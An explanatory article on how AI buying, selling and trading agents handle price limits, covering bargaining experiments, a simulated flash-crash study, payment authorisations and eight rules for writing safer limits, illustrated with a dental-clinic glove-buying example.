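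All 13 models also got worse deals when the opponent's messages gave honest hints about its attitude. Zhang and colleagues think friendly wording led the models to concede too much. The study's main scores average over narrow and wide bargaining ranges, so they don't show whether a generous limit still makes a newer model bargain less. Even so, an agent that never exceeds its ceiling may be buying badly.

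### The first offer usually wins

An agent that accepts the first tolerable price can also trigger somebody else's deterrent threshold. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

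When the search tool supplied the three best matches, some models chose almost as well as possible. But all the models strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, picking it 60% to 100% of the time and seldom picking the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold, with 60% of choices going to the first proposal and 13.3% to the third. The figures compare how often agents chose early and late proposals, so they don't measure how bad a first proposal would have to be before an agent refused it.

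Suppose a builder posts a price of 50,000 to put customers off a kitchen job that would cost him 8,000. A homeowner with 60,000 for a whole renovation asks her agent to find someone for the kitchen. The builder's booking system replies within a second, and the agent books him at 50,000. The next morning, two other builders reply with quotes of around 12,000. A put-off price deters people because they compare it with other prices, which an agent can't do if it books before other quotes arrive.

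The simulated market had no price as extreme as the builder's, which was about four times what his competitors quoted. Its prices varied around an average for each item. The agents knew the average total for their order, so they might have rejected a price like his.

Although searching takes AI agents little effort, most of these models contacted only a few businesses, even when given up to 100 search results. Longer lists also led to worse choices. Going from three results to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the list grew, and that didn't improve its choices.

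### Real belongings, sold without asking

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to real commerce. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees who wanted to sell or buy second-hand goods. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each person about their belongings, their prices and what they might want. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the other agents on the office messaging system, without going back to that person for approval.

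Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but employees exchanged goods for the deals from only one run. Every agent in that run used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would presumably have noticed this if the agent had asked him first.

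In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. Nobody exchanged goods based on these runs. Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had chosen.

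People with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A person might reasonably prefer nicer items at a worse price, but someone who can't tell that an agent is overpaying has no reason to lower its limit.

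Agents that revealed their ceiling didn't always end up paying it. In one all-Opus run, an agent looking for a bicycle said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they settled on $65. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same person, it got only $38, so facing a better negotiator may have cost the buyer more than revealing his limit did.

Neither project tested whether agents would search for badly set limits. Nobody planted a one-cent mattress or an absurdly priced kitchen among the listings, or told an agent to look for sellers' mistakes. Project Deal's participants were also colleagues, some of whom had asked their agents to be nice. A useful test would plant a few such prices among thousands of ordinary ones and record which agents found them, how long it took, and whether the agents accepted the deal or reported a likely error. Ordinary buyers found Amazon's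 penny goods almost immediately in 2014, so it would be surprising if an AI agent with suitable instructions couldn't. But the experiments so far don't show how often agents would look for such prices without being asked.

### Four hundred agents and one headline

An agent that sells at a bad price mostly hurts its owner, but many agents reacting the same way can move the price for everyone. Wang and Saxena studied this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026), using three recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

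Each model was first asked three times what it would do with 300 shares in each of 108 market situations. Half of the situations included an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When these models sold, they nearly always sold all or almost all of the shares.

Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a large price fall if the holding was already losing money, and Gemini often bought when the price fell.

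Wang and Saxena then put agents that followed these measured responses into a simulated market for a single $100 stock. Each agent managed 300 shares for one investor and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading agent took to make one. The agents acted at staggered times. A fall of at least 5% within the hour counted as a flash crash.

With 100 DeepSeek agents, a false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs. The rate rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more, the market crashed every time, whichever of the three models the agents used. At the smaller numbers, the other two models' crash rates were within eight percentage points of DeepSeek's.

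The models differed more when a large investor was selling and nobody had published anything false. Without agents, this selling lowered the price by 2.6%. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the market crashed in 32% of runs, and with 300, it crashed in 94%. It took more Gemini agents to cause crashes because they bought some of the shares as the price fell. The market crashed in 58% of runs with 600 Gemini agents and 92% with 800. Luna agents had no effect because they didn't trade on price changes alone.

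The headline crash happened because the agents sold faster than the large investor, who had more shares to sell but whose sale didn't cause a crash by itself. In this market, buyers who know that the stock is worth $100 buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price falls below that. The price therefore has to fall by $2.50 to attract buyers for 200 shares a second. The table applies this calculation to three of the simulated sales.

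| Sellers | Shares sold | Time | Shares per second | Fall needed to attract enough buyers | Average largest fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large investor | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| A larger investor in a hurry | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The calculation fits the two investors, who sell steadily, but the agents push the price down further than it predicts. Each agent sells all its shares in one order, so several large orders sometimes arrive close together by chance. In the simulation, as in 2010, each sale also moves the price more when the price is already volatile. When Wang and Saxena had the agents split their sales into four orders, the crashes disappeared with 200 agents but came back with 400.

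These investors' agents all used the same model, and its reaction to a headline worked much like a stop order that everybody had set at the same level, although none of them had placed one. An investor could not have found this trigger by reading the instructions he had given his agent.

Other changes to the simulation made crashes rarer without preventing them. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs, and 600 agents did so in 97%. Mixing the three models helped little, because all of them usually sold on the headline. In another check, Luna made live decisions while its own sales moved the price, and the market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents.

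### Limits that stop and limits that sell

Wang and Saxena also tested two controls that need no input from the AI model. An automatic freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. A pair of hard limits caps each agent at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position's value. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

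| Controls | False headline | Large investor selling | Larger investor in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The hard limits had less effect after the headline because the agents started selling before any of them had lost money. Even then, only 6% of those runs ended in a crash.

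Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3% loss. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own thresholds. A stop-loss is probably the more cautious setting for an investor if nobody else uses one.

In Wang and Saxena's 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents, a simulated version of the American price bands never paused trading. The orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average price used to set the bands fell along with the current price. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the worst fall in the last column grew from 17.3% to 35.9%.

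The drawback of the freeze is false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average, because their own trades had moved the price. It stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times. A looser setting caused fewer false alarms with both.

The simulation makes holding a falling stock look safer than it is, because the stock has a known value and there are always buyers who will pay close to it. An agent that stops selling can therefore expect the price to recover. Wang and Saxena also tested an 8% drop in the value itself, and agents with both controls again did better than agents that sold in a panic. But a real company's shares can keep falling for months, and an investor whose agent halts at 3% has to decide what to do next.

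The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on how actively investors trade the stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every headline run. Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026. That is enough agents, but they would have to hold the same stock and react the same way, and there is no public evidence of how often that happens. Robinhood's own limits would also apply to their orders.

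Published designs for such agents provide little protection by themselves. Wang and Saxena inspected the seven academic trading agents whose code was public, and none enforced a position limit or stop-loss outside the AI model. These were research prototypes that couldn't send orders to a broker, so the missing limits had done no harm yet. Anyone connecting one to a brokerage account would have to add these limits.

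### Warnings from the Bank of England

Real trading firms seem to be moving more slowly than the simulations. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But in *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that this could change quickly and that agents with similar responses could amplify volatility. She raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch.

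The Bank had already told Parliament that it was testing for herding among AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November its Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, added that agents might collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). These warnings concern what could happen, not a crash that AI agents have caused.

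A central bank has a reason to get involved even if every firm manages its own agents well. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that some failures arise from interactions between agents and are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. For example, a broker can halt its own customers' agents at a 3% loss but can't stop another broker's customers from selling.

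### Signing a limit in advance

In the bargaining experiments, the budget was written in the agent's instructions, so staying within it depended on the model. A payment system can check the budget separately and block any payment that exceeds it, as the hard limits did in the simulated stock market.

Google's Agent Payment Protocol, or AP2, is built around signed authorisations called "Mandates". Bansal and colleagues note that Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The signatures are cryptographic, so a computer can verify that the holder of a particular digital key approved a document and that nobody has altered it since.

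Suppose the restaurant owner signs an authorisation for fish at up to 90 a kilo, valid until Friday. If the payment system enforces this limit, her agent can't pay 120, even if it misreads its instructions or the supplier persuades it to. The authorisation also gives the supplier evidence that she approved the purchase, which could matter in a dispute over who is liable.

Such an authorisation is a binding commitment that she makes before she knows who will use it. The payment system would reject 120 but accept 89, and nobody can tell from the signature whether she chose the number carefully or just picked a high one. The authorisation doesn't protect her against an agent that buys at the first price below 90. If the supplier can read it, it may even make things worse, since Zhu and colleagues' sellers exploited budgets that the buyers had merely mentioned.

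Signed authorisations were still mostly a plan in mid-2026. Breeden said in June that shoppers mainly used AI agents for recommendations and still made the purchases themselves, while technology companies, payment systems and merchants worked on automating the purchase. She also warned that companies might develop separate protocols that don't work together. The British government planned to consult on how to regulate payments by AI agents.

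Breeden considered it unsettled how people should give consent when an agent makes many purchases. Unless the restaurant owner's authorisation also limits the quantity or the total, her agent can use it for every delivery that week.

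## Rules for writing limits that AI agents will meet

Besides a quantity limit, the restaurant owner's authorisation should name someone to ask in a shortage. The eight rules below are meant to keep a limit from committing its author to something she didn't intend. The words in brackets after each rule give its main support. "Inference" means the rule follows from the cases, but no regulator cited here requires it and no experiment has tested it. The regulations apply to trading firms and exchanges, so using them to advise a restaurant is partly inference too.

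### 1. Label every number and imagine it met at full volume (inference)

A program may use a number in the same way whether it is a price, a guard or a placeholder. B2C2's software could turn its placeholder of 10 bitcoin into a real order, which went well for B2C2 only because the price favoured the seller. A program should block any trade based on a number labelled as a placeholder.

Anyone who writes a price or a guard should ask whether they would be content if other people met it tonight, as many times as the system allows. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock may have looked reasonable for one stock, but surely nobody at the bank would have approved it for hundreds of stocks at once.

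A company with 400 such numbers that spends ten minutes on each needs about 67 hours, so it should start with those that can trigger a payment or delivery without anyone's approval.

### 2. Refuse instead of quoting an absurd price (inference)

David Getts could safely quote a ridiculous price because he left out the signature page. A builder with a booking site can't do that, so he should take down the listing or mark his dates as unavailable. If the site requires a price, he can ask customers to phone.

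He then loses the occasional customer who would have paid 50,000 for a job that costs him 8,000. If he would regret losing her, 50,000 is a real price, and he can list it for the one or two jobs he has time for.

Anyone who designs a form or rule that requires a number should also provide a way to decline. The market makers who posted stub quotes had no such option.

### 3. Give every standing offer an expiry date (inference)

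Standing offers need expiry dates. Some of the bids that sellers accepted on Binance in October 2025 had been placed in 2019. How long an offer should last depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. A builder's cost estimate may be good for a month, while a currency dealer's quote can be out of date in less than a second. Temporary permissions, such as Citigroup's loosening of a safeguard during the pandemic, also need expiry dates.

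Renewing offers is a nuisance, so people will be tempted to let software do it, which brings back the original problem. Expiry also removes some useful offers. An investor who wants to buy in a crash may find that his bid lapsed the week before, leaving sellers with one fewer buyer.

### 4. Cap quantity and rate as well as price (regulation)

Knight Capital's price check put no limit on the number of trades. ESMA's list of limits covers quantity and repetition as well as price.

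The builder can base the rate on how long he might take to notice a problem. If he sometimes ignores his email from Friday evening to Monday morning and has room for only two more jobs, the site should accept at most two bookings over a weekend. The cap has to apply to all customers combined, because a raider can book under forty names. It also has to count bookings the builder hasn't confirmed, a precaution missing from some of Knight's limits.

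Caps turn away honest customers on the busiest days. After a flood, the third family to click "book" has to wait until Monday, even if the builder could have found another crew.

### 5. Tie limits to a moving reference and stop if it is missing (regulation and inference)

American market makers must keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best national price. The restaurant owner could similarly replace her fixed ceiling of 90 with one set at 1.5 times the average of three suppliers' prices that morning. If fish averages 18, the ceiling would be 27.

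The second half of the rule is an inference from Citigroup's accident, in which missing price data disabled a warning. If the restaurant owner's agent can't get three prices, it should stop and ask her, even though some evenings she won't answer in time and the kitchen will have no fish.

A reference can also be available but wrong, and getting it from several sources helps only if they are independent. Wang and Saxena tested a similar safeguard in a simulated stock market, where agents could act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. This prevented the crashes that a false headline had caused. But when the check mistakenly passed the headline to half of the 400 agents, as it might if one news outlet copied another, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Similarly, fish suppliers who copy one another's prices are no better than a single source. A fixed outer limit that a person has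 to renew each month gives some protection if the reference drifts upwards.

### 6. Make important limits hard, and test them (regulation and experiment)

Soft warnings didn't stop Citigroup's trader, and Knight's unconnected limit didn't stop its router. American and European rules require limits that block orders automatically.

An agent should check its authority at the moment it commits. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiations, someone corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the deal is with another company, the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

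The limit also needs regular testing on every system that is supposed to have it, because a firm can easily forget one.

The strictest setting for a hard limit is not necessarily the best, because hard limits also interrupt legitimate business. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an automatic freeze took effect when the price fell by more than three standard deviations (a measure of how much prices normally vary) within a minute, which caused false alarms. Raising the trigger to five standard deviations cut the false alarms by more than a third with Gemini agents and by two thirds with DeepSeek agents. Combined with hard limits on each agent, the looser freeze still kept the average worst fall within 1.5 percentage points of the average without any agents.

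### 7. Separate the buyer's ceiling from its target, and hide it from the seller (experiment)

A buyer agent that knows only its price limit may accept any price below it, as Zhu and colleagues' buyers tended to do. The instructions in *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues' negotiation test, are a better model. The buyer must keep its limit secret and must not accept a price above it, but its score is the difference between the limit and the price it pays.

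*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. Her agent needs to know both figures, but a seller's agent could use the second to demand more.

In the tests, copies of each of ten models bargained with each other over a single item. Both sides knew each other's exact limit in some runs and only whether a deal was possible in others. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange one offer and one reply, a seller who made the offer took 68.8% of the gain without the exact figures and 97.3% with them. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. The information therefore helped whichever side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. More time to bargain reduced this advantage, as sellers who went first and knew the figures took 74.5% when six messages were allowed. Both limits were revealed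 together, so these results don't isolate the harm from revealing only the buyer's.

Secrecy can also prevent good deals. When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models, all six pairs scored better with full disclosure if the gap between the two limits was small. The score rewarded reaching a deal and splitting the gain evenly.

A skilled seller may work out the ceiling anyway. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model trained to sell one item while bargaining with three AI buyers whose budgets it couldn't see. In one example, the item cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The seller kept asking for the list price, and one buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then $32.50. That buyer had the highest budget, $38.37, and the seller accepted its last offer.

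Over the whole test, the trained model made 99.5% of its deals with the buyer who had the most to spend, and it captured 70% of the gap between cost and list price. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without this training, made 38% of its deals with that buyer and captured 18% of the gap. With five unfamiliar buyers, the trained model made 71% of its deals with the richest one, which is lower but still well above chance.

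A buying agent therefore shouldn't raise its offer just because the seller repeats a price. It can wait for other quotes. If the seller wants to know whether the buyer can pay, Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough money without showing its balance.

### 8. Reserve a right of review and fix the cancellation rules beforehand (court ruling and exchange rules)

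A contract should state who can cancel a deal, for what reasons and by what time. Quoine's contract gave it no power to cancel B2C2's trades, and American exchanges chose their 60% cutoff for canceling trades only after seeing who had lost.

Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a summary of the terms before committing, so that a person or another program can spot a disagreement. Under their proposal, the deal then becomes final after a waiting period. They note that cancellation windows work only when deals move at human speed, because a buyer who resells within seconds could make a deal hard to undo.

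A waiting period also delays the honest customers, who are usually the great majority. And it favors the builder, who can spend those hours looking for someone who will pay more.

### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers have argued for years about "last look", which gives a dealer a very short time to accept or reject a client's request to trade at the dealer's quoted price.

There is a good reason for last look: currencies have no central exchange, so dealers quote prices in many places at once. *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton, 2018) explains that the most common currencies may trade on more than 20 platforms. Suppose a dealer willing to sell 10 million euros in total shows that amount on ten platforms. A client who buys on all ten at once gets 100 million, much as a raider could book forty kitchens from a builder with room for two. Fast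 traders can also use an old quote before the dealer updates it.

In Cartea and colleagues' model of a market with one trading venue, last look narrows the gap between bid and ask because dealers lose less to the fastest traders. Slower traders also get better prices, but dealers can't tell them from the fastest ones and reject some of their most profitable trades. Slower traders may end up better or worse off, depending on how much a rejection costs them. If traders can choose between a venue with last look and one without it, the venue with last look doesn't always offer the narrower gap.

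Barclays showed how a dealer can abuse this right. Its system held each order for a set time and rejected it if the price moved too far against the bank. Suppose a client asks to buy a million euros at $1.1000 each. If the price rises to $1.1003 during the hold, the bank rejects the order, and the client pays $300 more elsewhere. If the price falls to $1.0997, the bank accepts the order and gains $300.

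New York's financial regulator found that many of the trades Barclays rejected between 2009 and 2014 did not come from fast traders exploiting old quotes. Courthouse News quotes a managing director's email telling support staff to "just obfuscate and stonewall" in response to enquiries. The bank paid a $150 million penalty, according to DW's *Additional forex scandal fine for Barclays* (2015).

According to Steptoe's *NYDFS cracks down on last look*, the regulator objected to the use of last look as a general filter against unprofitable orders, not to last look itself. Barclays switched to a symmetric check, which also rejects trades when the price has moved too far against the customer. In the example, this check would reject both orders or accept both. But the bank forgot to update one platform, and 7% of its trading volume stayed under the old check until August 2015, according to London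 South East's *Barclays pays USD150 million over foreign exchange trading probe*.

Principle 17 of the industry's voluntary FX Global Code allows last look only as a way to control risk. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) explains that the dealer may check that the details are correct, that the client has enough credit and that the quoted price is still close to the current one. The dealer shouldn't invite orders it doesn't intend to accept, and generally shouldn't trade on what it learns from an order while deciding whether to accept it. It should also disclose how long the check takes and whether it is symmetric. Clients should be suspicious if a dealer takes longer to reject than to accept, or if prices often react strongly when they deal with it.

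Britain's FCA adds that any delay longer than these checks take is inconsistent with the code. The latest version changed five of the code's 55 principles but not this one, according to Lambert's *Updated FX Global Code Published* (2025).

How well dealers follow it is less clear. FF News reports that hold times on one platform, EBS Direct, averaged only 12 milliseconds in 2022. Barzykin (2026), in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making*, writes that institutions now decide as soon as they receive a request. But Barzykin works at HSBC, a large dealer. Lambert (2025), in *UK Regulator Renews Recognition of FX Global Code*, writes that asymmetric hold times still occur in the market, especially on platforms with several dealers.

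Dealers may need last look less than they think. In one of Barzykin's numerical examples, a dealer gains nothing by rejecting trades if requests arrive within 100 milliseconds of the quote, even before counting the business it loses when clients get tired of rejections.

A builder's review takes hours, so he has far more room to abuse it than a currency dealer does. To limit this, he could promise to answer by six the same evening and to check only whether he has a crew and whether either side made a typing error. A better offer from someone else wouldn't be a valid reason to refuse.

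### A buying policy before and after

A chain of dental clinics uses 500 boxes of gloves a week and normally pays 8 a box. It paid 35 in a past shortage, so it lets its AI buying agent pay up to 40. The agent checks the warehouse every minute and orders 500 boxes whenever it finds fewer than 2,000. These figures are invented.

One night, when the warehouse holds 1,900 boxes, a supplier's AI agent offers 500 boxes at 60 each and lowers its price by 5 at a time. The clinics' agent refuses until the price reaches 40, then accepts. This takes a few seconds. A minute later the warehouse still holds 1,900 boxes because the order hasn't arrived, so the clinics' agent orders 500 more. The supplier's agent now starts at 40.

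After 40 orders in about 40 minutes, the supplier runs out. The clinics have bought 20,000 boxes, enough for 40 weeks, for 800,000. At the normal price, the boxes would have cost 160,000.

The table compares this policy with one that follows the eight rules.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target price | None | 8 or less, after getting at least three quotes |
| Ceiling | 40 | 1.25 times the middle quote from other suppliers, and never above 12 |
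| Quantity | 500 boxes per order, any number of orders | 600 boxes a week, including boxes on order |
| If quotes are missing | No instruction | Stop and ask the purchasing manager |
| Expiry | None | The limit of 12 lapses each month unless the manager renews it |
| Enforcement | The agent's instructions | The payment system, with a test order each month |
| In a shortage | The agent pays up to 40 | The manager can approve up to 40 for one week's supply |
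| Cancellation | None agreed | Until noon the next working day, for errors listed in the contract |
| Most it can overpay in this example | 640,000 in 40 minutes | 1,200 in a week |

Other suppliers are quoting about 8, so the new policy sets the ceiling at 10. If the clinics' agent follows its instructions, it will probably buy elsewhere for about 8. But even if it ignores them and accepts the first price the payment system allows, it can buy only 600 boxes at 10 each, about 1,200 more in total than they would cost elsewhere.

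The ceiling doesn't depend on what the clinics have paid. If it did, each purchase at the ceiling would raise the next one, from 10 to 12.50 and then to about 15.60. The fixed limit of 12 protects the clinics if the other suppliers raise their quotes together or one seller poses as several.

The new policy will sometimes cost money. If a supplier clearing its warehouse offers 5,000 boxes overnight at 5 each, the agent can't accept, and the clinics may miss a saving of 15,000. Suppliers may also charge slightly more because they have to set the boxes aside until noon.

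In a real shortage, the price might rise from 30 to 34 while the manager is asleep, which would add 2,000 to the cost of a week's supply. It would take 320 such nights for the clinics to lose as much as they lost in one under the old policy. They can wait because they have nearly four weeks' stock. A restaurant can't store fresh fish for that long, so it would need a faster way to reach somebody, or permission to pay more for a very small quantity.

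### When to bind oneself on purpose

Most of these rules protect someone's freedom to say no, but sometimes that freedom causes the problem, as in Schelling's examples of the time-locked vault and the strike threat.

A binding threshold makes sense if the other side would behave differently knowing that the author couldn't back out, and if the author could accept the result. It can also attract business. Cartea and colleagues note that some currency platforms advertise that they don't allow last look, which appeals to traders who need to know that a trade will go through.

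The dental clinics might use a binding limit to get a better price. Suppose they announce that their agent can't pay more than 7.50 a box for the next three weeks. A supplier whose costs are 6 a box would do better to accept than to lose the sale, as long as it believes them. Any buyer can claim a low limit, so the clinics need proof, such as a signed authorisation that the supplier can read and the payment system enforces. Reid and colleagues also suggest using smart contracts to make promises enforceable. This limit has to be public, unlike the emergency ceiling of 40.

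If the suppliers accept, the clinics save 750 on 1,500 boxes. If they all refuse, the clinics will run out of stock during the fourth week. Binding themselves for a whole quarter could save 3,250, but it could also leave dentists without gloves. The limit therefore needs an end date early enough that the clinics won't run out, and they should choose it before they bind themselves. This strategy rests on Schelling's argument, and the experiments with AI sellers haven't tested it.

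The clinics may also want an exception for emergencies, but that would weaken the commitment. If they announce that the limit lapses when they have fewer than 500 boxes left, a supplier that can estimate their stock knows how long to wait.
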